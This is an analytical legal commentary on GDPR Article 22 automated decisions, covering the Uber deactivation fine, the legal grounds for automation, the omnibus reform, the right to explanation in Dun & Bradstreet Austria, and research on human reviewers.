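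In its decision on automated deactivations, dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later, the AP fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the decision covered two kinds of deactivation. Uber's systems blocked accounts temporarily when Uber suspected fraud. They also blocked accounts when customers rated a driver too low, either temporarily or, if the ratings stayed low, permanently. The AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of these deactivations. It considered their effect significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything through Uber.

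According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the AP found that Uber had violated the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers less about the automated decisions than Article 13 requires. Uber has since ended both violations. It has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

The AP included temporary blocks, going further than the District Court, which held in 2021 that suspending drivers for suspected fraud had no lasting effect on them. The AP's view is easier to defend for a driver who pays his rent from week to week than for one whose account is restored after an hour. Uber says that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, so the effect of brief suspensions is likely to be an issue in the appeal.

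According to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber insists that it never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports a weaker claim, that Uber no longer closes accounts permanently by automated means alone. That claim would be compatible with the AP's finding. Uber also objects that the regulator examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", as ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) reported, and points out that drivers can now get a human review and appeal.

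Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. At that rate, the total across all years would be in the hundreds, which is small for a company of Uber's size. The argument has a legal basis, since the GDPR lists the number of people affected among the factors that determine a fine. But the figure covers only one year and excludes drivers the software blocked for suspected fraud, who are probably a much larger group. Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the AP has not published its own count.

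The AP based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover of about EUR 44.5 billion. The fine is a little under half the legal maximum of 4% of turnover, or EUR 1.78 billion. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, EUR 1.2 billion in 2023.

Uber also faces a collective action in the Netherlands. The claimant foundation argues in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, that Uber's system sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. The claim covers anyone who has driven for Uber since December 2020 in seven countries, including the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom. Economists hired by the foundation made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data now earn less per hour, by an average of EUR 7,508 a year. If the estimate is correct, it would provide the evidence of lasting harm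 that was missing when the District Court considered ride allocation in 2021.

### Example: 400 flags in a day

Suppose a food delivery company uses software to flag couriers for suspected fraud, and one employee reviews 400 flags in an eight-hour day. She has an average of 72 seconds for each flag, or 63 if she takes an hour of breaks.

This looks bad for the company but does not settle the matter, because some flags are quick to check. If the software reports that two accounts use the same identity document, the reviewer can compare the documents in ten seconds. It takes much longer to judge whether a courier made a detour to inflate his pay, because she would have to look at the map and the traffic that evening, and perhaps ask him whether a road was closed.

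The average also doesn't show how she divides her time. Suppose she dismisses 380 of the flags as false alarms after 30 seconds each. That takes three hours and ten minutes, and leaves 14 and a half minutes for each of the remaining 20. If those are the only couriers whose accounts she closes, then everyone who lost their work had a proper review. Now suppose she closes 380 accounts after 30 seconds each and spends the rest of the day on 20 difficult cases. The average is still 72 seconds, but 380 people have lost their income without a proper review.

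A court or regulator would next ask what that screen shows. She can form her own view if she sees the courier's full history and the data behind the flag, but not if she sees only a risk score and two buttons. It also matters whether she may dismiss a flag on her own authority, and whether the company judges her by the number of flags she clears. A target of 400 a day would be damaging evidence, because it would mean that the company had chosen to allow so little time for each courier.

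Another test is how often she overrules the software. She handles 8,000 flags in a month of 20 working days. Suppose she dismisses eight of them, or one in a thousand. The software may be extremely accurate, or she may be approving whatever it proposes. To find out, the company could have a colleague reassess 200 of the confirmed flags without seeing the software's conclusion. If the colleague would have dismissed 30 of them, the first reviewer is missing an error in about one of every seven cases, and her review looks like a formality.

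If the colleague agreed with all 200 decisions, that would suggest they were correct, but it would not prove that a human took them. Article 22 applies to correct automated decisions as well as wrong ones. The company would still need case notes or similar evidence that the reviewer had examined the files herself.

Finally, the company must say when the block takes effect. If the software suspends a courier as soon as it flags him, and the reviewer doesn't reach his file until the next morning, he has already lost an evening's earnings without any human involvement. The review may make a permanent closure a human decision, but on the AP's approach in the Uber case, the suspension itself could still breach Article 22, however careful the review is.

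The company would probably lose, because its reviewer spends 72 seconds on each flag, has no contact with couriers and dismisses only one flag in a thousand. Its position would be much better if the software suspended nobody and the reviewer spent 15 minutes on each account she closed.

### Whether a thin layer of review defeats the rule

Critics have long objected that the word "solely", which Parliament tried and failed to widen in 2014, makes Article 22 too easy to avoid. By letting software do nearly all the work and having an employee make the final choice, a company can escape both the prohibition and the duties that come with it. Metikoš makes this point about the right to an explanation. In many situations a human takes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part, and Metikoš argues that the people affected have just as much interest in knowing how the algorithm works.

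In the Uber case, the Court of Appeal found that the decision about one driver was not solely automated because Uber had interviewed him. He therefore also failed to establish a right to information about the software that had flagged him. The other three drivers won on both points, although the software had probably played much the same part in all four cases. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for information even though the decision was not fully automated.

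Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, stresses that the Court of Appeal rejected Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop" on the facts. Uber had a specialised team, written protocols and a rule that two people must agree, but it lost because it could not show that they had made a difference. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score can itself be the decision if a third party draws strongly on it, even when someone else formally has the last word. It is less clear whether that reasoning also covers a score that one department of a company passes to another.

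This deals with fake reviews, but it only partly answers the criticism because a company can still avoid Article 22 with a real review that is not very good. The Court of Appeal considered whether a human had actually intervened, but did not examine whether the interview had been fair or the conclusion correct. An honest reviewer who nearly always trusts the software may well satisfy the test.

Exposing a token review is also slow and expensive, and until someone challenges it, the review serves the company quite well. The four drivers sued in October 2020 and lost in 2021. Three of them won on appeal in 2023, but they had the support of a union and a campaign group. A driver acting alone would probably not have got that far, and would not have known in advance whether Uber's records would help him. Regulators are better placed because they can demand the records, but the decision on deactivations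 still came six years after the French complaint.

IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) predicts that courts and regulators will look to Uber's appeal for guidance on the line between flagging a case for a person and rubber-stamping. The appeal may not provide it. The AP found that no human took part at all, and Uber's main answer on permanent deactivations is that one did. If the court can settle that dispute from the company's records, it may never need to decide how much review is enough.

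## Choosing a legal ground for an automated decision

A controller that lets software alone make a significant decision about someone needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2): contract, authorisation by law or explicit consent. It must choose one before it starts, because the prohibition applies whether or not anyone complains.

An exception lifts only the ban in Article 22, so the controller also needs a lawful basis under Article 6 for using the personal data. Article 6 allows a company to process data for its legitimate interests, such as preventing fraud, if the person's interests do not outweigh them, but Article 22 has no such exception. An online marketplace may therefore screen its traders for fraud, but its interest in doing so does not entitle it to let the software close a trader's account. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a case note on the SCHUFA ruling, also links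 automated decisions to the general principles in Article 5 and to the duties to inform people in Articles 13 to 15.

### Decisions necessary for a contract

The contract exception covers decisions necessary to enter into or perform a contract. A credit check is an example of the first, and an insurer's automatic settlement of a claim is an example of the second.

The exception does not apply if the decision serves another of the controller's purposes. A bank has to judge whether a customer can repay a loan before lending to him, but it does not have to predict whether he will soon move to a competitor. Credit agencies also have difficulty relying on the exception. SCHUFA had no contract with OQ, who had applied to another company for her loan. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a" data controller, so an agency could argue that the lender's contract is sufficient. It would still have to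 show that the lender needed the score to conclude that contract.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what has to be "necessary". On the strict reading, the automation must be necessary, which it is not if a human could have taken the same decision reasonably well. On the looser reading, only the decision must be necessary, and the controller may choose how to take it.

The grammar slightly favours the looser reading, as the exception applies "if the decision" is necessary and does not mention the method. However, "the decision" refers back to paragraph 1, where it means a decision based solely on automated processing. The looser reading would also leave little of the prohibition in the area the legislators wrote it for, because almost every lender, insurer and landlord must decide on an applicant before signing a contract, and almost all of them could then automate that decision.

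The Article 29 Working Party took the strict view in its 2018 guidelines. An automated decision is not necessary if the controller could achieve the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means, and the controller must show that it could not. But the Working Party accepted that automation may be necessary when the alternatives are impractical. For example, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a job may be unable to find suitable candidates unless software first sifts out the irrelevant applications.

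In *Meta Platforms* (2023), a case about personalised advertising on Facebook, the Court of Justice was similarly strict about the contract ground in Article 6. It required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the purpose of the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. The judgment did not concern Article 22, but it would be odd to read "necessary" less strictly there, where the risk to the person is generally greater.

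### Example: an online lender

Suppose an online lender receives 6,000 applications a month for loans of EUR 2,000. Its software checks the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and accepts or refuses each application within a minute. An employee would need 15 minutes for the same check, and the applicant would hear back the next working day.

On the strict reading, the lender should first ask whether it could use employees instead. It would need 1,500 hours of work a month, or ten people working 150 hours each. At EUR 40 an hour, this costs EUR 60,000 a month, or EUR 10 per application. If the lender accepts half of the applicants, the cost is EUR 20 per loan, which is 1% of the amount it lends. The lender could still lend at that cost, and most people who borrow to replace a washing machine can wait a day for an answer, so the lender probably could not rely on the contract exception.

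The result could be different for very small loans. If the lender offered loans of EUR 200, the same check would cost 10% of each loan, and the lender could argue much more convincingly that a human process would not work. The strict reading therefore does not forbid all automated lending, but its result depends on volumes and costs that a court may assess differently from the lender.

On the looser reading, these calculations are irrelevant. The lender needs a decision because it must assess whether applicants can repay, and it may leave that decision to software even if it has employees free to make it. Supporters of this reading can also question whether having a person decide is less intrusive. An applicant may prefer to have software read her bank statements rather than a stranger, who may also be prejudiced.

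The lender could avoid the argument by asking for explicit consent and offering a human decision to anyone who declines. If 5% of applicants chose the human route, its staff would assess 300 applications a month, which would take 75 hours and cost EUR 3,000. This is far cheaper than reviewing every application, though the lender can't be sure the share will stay at 5%.

### Decisions authorised by law

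A controller may also automate a decision if EU law or the law of a Member State authorises it. That law must apply to the controller and lay down suitable protections for the people affected. Recital 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion, and keeping a service secure and reliable, as possible purposes of such a law. A tax office that issues assessments by computer would normally rely on this exception. Member States have used it in quite different ways.

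The law has to allow the decision itself, not just the processing of data in general. A contract clause or an industry's code of conduct does not count as a law. In the SCHUFA case, the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's provision on the use of credit scores was compatible with the GDPR. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court and held that any law allowing such decisions must also respect Articles 5 and 6. For instance, a national parliament cannot decide in advance that a credit agency's interests always outweigh those of the people it scores.

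Article 22(3) does not apply directly to a decision authorised by law, so the person has to look for her safeguards in the authorising law. Given the Court's reading of recital 71, a law that provides no right to human intervention is unlikely to be valid, but she may have to go to court to establish this.

### Explicit consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For an automated decision it must also be explicit, so the person must state it expressly, for example by signing a declaration or ticking a box provided for that purpose. Accepting a company's general terms and conditions does not count. The person must also know that software will make the decision and roughly how the software works, since someone who has only allowed a bank to "process her data" has not agreed to let software refuse her a loan.

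The most common weakness of consent as a legal ground is that it is not freely given. If the online lender tells applicants to accept an automated decision or go elsewhere, it makes the loan conditional on consent it may not need in order to lend, and a court is likely to reject that consent. The lender can solve this by offering a human decision, as long as applicants who choose it do not face higher interest or a wait of several weeks as a penalty. Valid consent is harder to obtain where one side has much more power than the other. A courier who depends on a delivery platform for his income can hardly refuse when it asks him to accept automatic suspensions, and most employees and benefit applicants are in the same position.

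People can withdraw their consent at any time. Withdrawal does not undo earlier decisions, but the controller can no longer rely on that consent for later ones, so a company that makes repeated decisions about the same person needs another method ready. People who consent also keep the safeguards. An applicant who agreed to an automated decision can still ask for a human to reconsider it, on the same terms as someone whose decision fell under the contract exception.

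### Health, biometric and other special category data

If a decision relies on special category data, the controller must also satisfy Article 22(4), and a contract is not enough for that.

An online life insurer's software might refuse an applicant because she has diabetes. Even if the insurer can show that the automated decision was necessary for the contract, it may not base the decision on her diagnosis unless she explicitly consented to that use or a suitable law permits it. Her consent may not be valid, because an applicant who withholds it will probably not get a policy. The insurer may be safer letting software handle only applications from people without health problems and giving the rest to an underwriter. If the underwriter really decides, Article 22 does not apply, but the insurer still needs a ground under Article 9, the general rule on sensitive data, to use the diagnosis.

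Biometric data belongs to the special categories only if the controller uses it to identify someone uniquely. A photograph in a personnel file does not qualify, but a factory gate that compares workers' faces with stored templates processes special category data. If the gate automatically locks out a worker it fails to recognise and he loses a day's pay, the employer would need his explicit consent or a specific law, and workers can rarely give consent freely to an employer.

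Controllers can also use sensitive data without collecting it under that label. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian register that published the names of officials' partners, the Court of Justice held that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is special category data. A lender whose software uses payments to a pharmacy or a church could therefore fall under the stricter rule, even if no field in its database is labelled "health" or "religion".

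### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Legislators may settle the dispute about necessity before the Court of Justice does. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the data omnibus to simplify the GDPR and several other data laws. The Commission had gathered views for four weeks that autumn, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The AI omnibus, which amends the AI Act, has moved faster and is already in force.

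The Commission proposed two changes to Article 22. The first would replace the opening words about a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. The second would adopt the looser reading of the contract exception, which would apply even if the decision "could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Both passages appear in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), a June draft that shows the member states' changes alongside the Commission's wording.

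The second change matters more for the online lender, which would no longer have to explain why ten employees could not do the work. The Commission kept one limit. Under recital 38, a controller choosing between equally effective automated systems should use the less intrusive one. The lender should therefore use a model based only on income and debts if one based on a year of bank transactions predicts defaults no better. But the recital does not stop the lender from using the more intrusive model if it is even slightly better.

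The first change would make less difference than it seems. A rule that allows decisions "only where" an exception applies still forbids all other decisions, and people would keep their right to human intervention. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might read the conditions of a permission more broadly. The Court of Justice has built its case law on the present wording, and lawyers would argue that the new text was meant to change that case law.

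### How the member states responded

On 11 February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that they examined whether it would simplify compliance, improve legal certainty and protect fundamental rights, and raised serious concerns. One of their main objections was to a narrower definition of personal data. This also matters for automated decisions, because Article 22 cannot protect someone whose data no longer counts as personal in the hands of the company making the decision about her.

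The first compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the national governments, also dates from February. It dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and noted that the new definition of personal data appeared to have been dropped too.

But the looser reading returned in a weaker form. In its compromise text of 15 April 2026, the Council of the EU kept the prohibition and left the clarification on necessity to recital 38. The Council's presidency had considered the joint opinion again while preparing its second compromise. The June draft likewise restores the data subject's "right not to be subject to" an automated decision, and recital 38 explains that a controller may use software even if a human could also take the decision.

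The clarification carries less weight in a recital than it would in the article. But it would explain a word that the article leaves open, so the lender could cite it in its defence. An applicant could reply that the legislators had deliberately kept the sentence out of the article, and neither side could be confident of winning.

The June draft would add two grounds to Article 9 for processing special category data, one for checking a person's identity with biometric data that she controls and one for data that remains in an AI system by accident. Neither would be enough for an automated decision, because the draft left Article 22's rule on special category data unchanged, and that rule accepts only explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The draft would also excuse some small businesses, such as craftsmen, from telling customers things they probably know already,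 but not businesses that take automated decisions.

The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU published a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026), the same day. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the ambassadors had failed to adopt an earlier compromise on 7 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("more AI training, less data protection").

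Public debate about the 179-page mandate (document ST 14756/26) has concentrated on cookies, pseudonymised data and AI training. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers these and the use of sensitive data, but does not mention Article 22. The June draft may not match the mandate's wording on automated decisions, because the governments negotiated for another four months and amended the GDPR part again in October. A company that hopes to rely on recital 38 should therefore consult the October document itself, though it is only one side's opening position.

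### Parliament and the arguments on both sides

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026 that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break, your rights are not* explained that the draft left some subjects open because the political groups disagreed about them.

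Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy organisation noyb examined them in its *Ranking* and, Rijo reports, rated 248 from the centre-right European People's Party as weakening privacy. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The EU's heads of state and government had asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, so that deadline will pass before negotiations start.

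The business case for the omnibus rests mostly on certainty and competitiveness. In *Digital omnibus* (2026), the technology industry's trade association DIGITALEUROPE called the proposal a necessary first step but "largely an administrative clean-up" that leaves most of the decisive rules intact. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called the Council's retreat from simplifying the GDPR a step in completely the wrong direction. The argument from certainty has some force for Article 22, because the online lender cannot know today whether a court will consider EUR 10 per application a reasonable price for human judgment, and it risks a large fine if it guesses wrong.

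Civil society groups reply that the Commission is presenting a loss of protection as a simplification. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* (2026) objects that the proposal turns a prohibition into a permission and loosens the test of necessity. EDRi also warns that the omnibus could make working conditions more automated and harder to contest. Of the two objections to the proposal, the one about necessity is stronger. Legislators could give companies certainty in other ways, such as by stating the loan size or number of applications above which automation counts as necessary. The Commission instead chose to remove the comparison with a human process, which gives companies certainty by deciding nearly every case in their favour.

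In February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced its own Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow significant automated decisions even when none of the three exceptions applies, as long as the controller offers safeguards. Stricter conditions still apply to special category data. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the UK regulator still expects a human reviewer to have real authority for a decision to fall outside these rules.

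## Providing human intervention, a hearing and an explanation

When a controller may automate a decision, Article 22(3) still entitles the affected person to have a human reconsider it, to give her own account and to contest the result. She can use these rights properly only if she knows that software made the decision and why, so they depend on the GDPR's rules on information. The Court of Justice interpreted those rules in 2025 in a case about a phone contract costing EUR 10 a month.

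### Notice before the decision

Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people that it takes automated decisions, to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to explain how the decisions could affect them. The Article 29 Working Party wanted controllers to illustrate these effects with "real, tangible examples".

A privacy notice must do more than list the types of data used in an automated decision. In March 2022 the Swedish data protection authority fined Klarna Bank, whose notice listed the use of contact, identification and financial information but did not explain which combinations led to a refusal. Mike reports that the authority required a notice to describe the circumstances that always result in a refusal. An applicant can then check her record for those circumstances before she applies.

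Article 13 requires a notice to list rights such as access and erasure, but not the right to human intervention. Recital 71 partly fills this gap by including "specific information to the data subject" among the safeguards. People are unlikely to request a review they don't know about, so a careful controller mentions this right in the notice and again when it announces the decision.

### The request and the time limit

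The GDPR prescribes no form for the request, so an email is enough. The review is free unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Under Article 12(3), the controller must tell the person what action it has taken without undue delay and within one month of receiving the request. It may take two further months if the request is complex or the controller has received many requests, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. If the controller refuses to act, it must explain why within the same one-month limit and tell the person that they can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

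The two-month extension exists for requests that take longer to deal with, which suggests that a bank should finish the review by the deadline. A bank might argue that it only has to announce by then that a review is under way.

Even one month can be too long, because by then a flat will have gone to someone else and a courier may have missed his rent. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) calls this reviewer a "human out of the loop" because she steps in only on request and after the decision has taken effect.

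### What the reviewer must be able to see and change

Under Article 22(3), the human intervention need only come from the controller, so the reviewer is normally an employee of the company that made the decision. The person affected by the decision has no right to an independent reviewer.

Under the EU guidelines, the reviewer needs the same authority and competence as someone who takes part in the original decision. The UK regulator, the ICO, quotes the guidelines' requirement for a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", which here includes anything the person affected by the decision has added. The ICO also notes that a controller with a lawful automated system has to provide such a review only in individual cases.

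The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) discussed the reviewer's working conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), reviewers should be able to override the system without fear of repercussions and have all the information they need on a clear screen. In a May 2026 checklist, the EDPS (2026) adds that systems posing a high risk to people need a more formal and robust process, while a lighter one may be enough for others. The checklist is for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper also recommends it to companies.

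If the reviewer can only send a refused loan application back through the same software, the applicant gets a second automated decision.

A written statement can be enough to satisfy the right to express a point of view, which does not guarantee a meeting. The right to contest goes further, allowing the person to argue that the data are wrong, that the software gave too much weight to a factor, or that the controller had no legal ground for automating the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert regard the right to contest as the main purpose of Article 22(3) and human intervention as the minimum needed to achieve it. The controller should therefore respond to the person's arguments, although the article does not expressly require a reasoned answer.

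### What the text leaves open

Article 22(3) does not specify whether the decision is suspended during the review. Suspension matters a great deal if software has closed a courier's account or stopped someone's benefit, but little to someone refused a loan, since suspending the refusal would not give her the money. Article 18 may offer some help, as it lets people who contest the accuracy of their data restrict its use while the controller checks it. A courier who disputes his location records could use it to stop the company from relying on them during the check, but Article 18 does not expressly require the company to reopen his account.

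The text also does not specify whether a second reviewer must handle a further complaint, or whether the first reviewer may rely on the software's recommendation. The guidelines call for a thorough assessment, which suggests that the first reviewer may consider the recommendation but must be able to give her own reasons for agreeing with it.

### The phone contract in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer whom the courts call CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough to pay EUR 10 a month. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment.

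Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little beyond the fact that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more. On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the company had not told CK enough. The decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so because it considered that the company had complied, although CK had received no new information since the judgment.

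CK then sued the city in the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose the data it had used about her, its mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what the company disclosed.

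The court had good reason to want such a check, because the information CK had received showed a very good credit standing, whereas the actual profile had classed her as unable to afford the phone contract. In February 2022 the court asked the Court of Justice how much Dun & Bradstreet had to explain. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

### What counts as an explanation

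The case concerned Article 15(1)(h), which lets people request the same "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide in advance. The Court of Justice first compared the words for "meaningful" in different language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean useful and the Romanian word means relevant, while the German and English words can also mean easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to satisfy all of them.

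The Court said the main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), because someone who does not know the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. It therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it produced. The controller must concisely and intelligibly describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

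The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the test for an explanation as whether the person can understand which of her data the controller used and how. A formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this test, because most people could not understand either. The controller can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might say that it would have accepted the applicant if her income had been EUR 300 higher.

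Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result if the Vienna court confirmed that this result differed from the score it had given CK. Checking whether the underlying data are correct falls instead under the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1).

The Court required less mathematical detail than CK's expert had asked for. This is better for most applicants, because a formula with 40 variables would not tell them what to write when contesting a decision. But someone who suspects that a scoring model treats women or foreigners worse will learn little from a statement about her own income.

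The judgment gives controllers limited guidance on how to write an explanation. Privacy Laws & Business notes that the Court did not say how to describe "the procedure and principles". The point is fair, although two of the lawyers who wrote that analysis had represented Dun & Bradstreet in the case.

Decisions made by complex models are particularly hard to explain. Mike describes techniques such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each piece of data contributed to one result without revealing the whole model. These techniques only approximate the model's behaviour, and critics warn that they can leave out important parts of its logic. A wrong approximation does not describe the principles "actually applied". A lender can avoid this risk by using a simpler model whose reasoning its staff can read directly, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for decisions with serious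 consequences.

### Trade secrets

Under the ruling, a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where this would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision because national law cannot settle such questions in advance, as the Court had said in the SCHUFA case. Secrecy may limit the information a person receives, but it cannot justify withholding all of it.

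This protects her from a company that routinely invokes secrecy. But it does not speed up her request, and she has to trust the authority's assessment of material she never sees. Mike cites research by Metikoš and Ausloos which found that partial disclosure may leave people unable to check a system for bias or error.

### The older dispute over a right to explanation

Before this ruling, lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is not binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the articles required certain disclosures but no full explanation of individual decisions. Selbst and Powles replied that meaningful information about the logic of a decision must include some explanation of it, and Kaminski took a similar view.

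The Court sided with those who saw a right to an explanation, although it accepted that controllers need not disclose the full algorithm. It used recital 71 to interpret Article 15(1)(h), much as it had in the SCHUFA case. Article 15(1)(h) requires the information "at least" in Article 22 cases, and national courts disagree about whether it also covers partly automated decisions. The Austrian and German rulings of 2026 on credit scores require an actual Article 22 decision for the right to apply.

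Edwards and Veale, also writing in 2017, warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to explanation looks like a remedy but gives people little real protection. CK's case supports their warning. More than five years after an Austrian court had ruled in her favour, she was still litigating over what the company had to tell her. Even an explanation would not have given her the phone contract, because someone would still have had to reconsider the refusal.

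### Example: a refused credit card

Suppose an online bank lets software decide who gets a credit card. The bank relies on explicit consent and offers a human decision to anyone who prefers one.

On 1 March a woman applies for a card with a limit of EUR 2,000. According to the application page, software will assess her income, debts and payment history, an unpaid debt of more than EUR 500 always leads to a refusal, and she can ask for a person to review the result. She has no such debt and consents, but the software gives her 61 of the 70 points she needs and refuses the card within a minute. The refusal identifies the decision as automated and includes a link for requesting a review.

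On 3 March she asks for an explanation and a review. The bank has until 3 April to respond. If it needs longer, it must tell her so and give its reasons by that date, and it then has until 3 June.

The bank should explain first, so that she knows what to contest. On 10 March it writes that the software estimated her income from the salaries paid into her account over three months. The software found two payments of EUR 2,400 and averaged them over the three months, which gave EUR 1,600 a month. With a monthly income of EUR 2,400, she would have scored 73 points and received the card. The bank does not send its formula, as it is not required to.

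She can now see that the problem arose because she had changed jobs and gone a month without pay. On 12 March she sends her new employment contract, which shows a permanent job at EUR 2,400 a month. Without the explanation, she might instead have sent proof of her savings, which the software never considered.

The reviewer sees the salary payments, the points for each factor and the contract, and she may grant the card without asking a manager. The software's arithmetic was correct, so she has to judge whether EUR 1,600 is a realistic measure of what this applicant earns. She decides that it is not, approves the card on 20 March and tells the applicant why.

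If the new job were instead temporary and ended in May, the reviewer could reasonably refuse the card or offer a lower limit. Her answer should mention the contract and explain why it did not change her mind. If the bank wrote only that it had "confirmed the decision after manual review", the applicant could not tell whether anyone had read her letter, and she could complain to the supervisory authority or go to court.

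### What experiments show about human reviewers

The safeguard depends on a human correcting at least some of the software's mistakes. Psychologists have long studied two tendencies that could prevent this. Automation bias means following a computer's advice uncritically, and algorithm aversion means disregarding advice because it comes from a computer. Some research has also found that people rely on a computer selectively, when it confirms what they already believe.

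The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals who do this kind of work. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay.

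The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would work or repay. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models used neither characteristic and were less accurate, at about 85% compared with 92%.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They worked without AI (460 people), with the fair model's advice (474) or with the generic model's advice (477). The researchers told them whether the model took account of gender and nationality, and showed them how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The professionals' payment depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

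They followed the advice surprisingly little. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model, whichever model they had, but those with AI earned no more than those without.

The advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory generic model as the fair one. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination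 and may perpetuate it.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. These participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers are a small group, but their tendency to put the company first is worrying for Article 22(3), because the people who review decisions under it usually work for the company that made them.

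The experiment did not directly test the right to human intervention, because the professionals made the original choice and no applicant could complain or send in a missing document. A reviewer who reads a letter about a change of job has information that the software lacked. The participants thought they were most useful for judging an applicant's particular situation. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, similarly found in a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A review therefore seems most likely to help when the person contributes new facts, and least likely when an employee just looks at the same data again.

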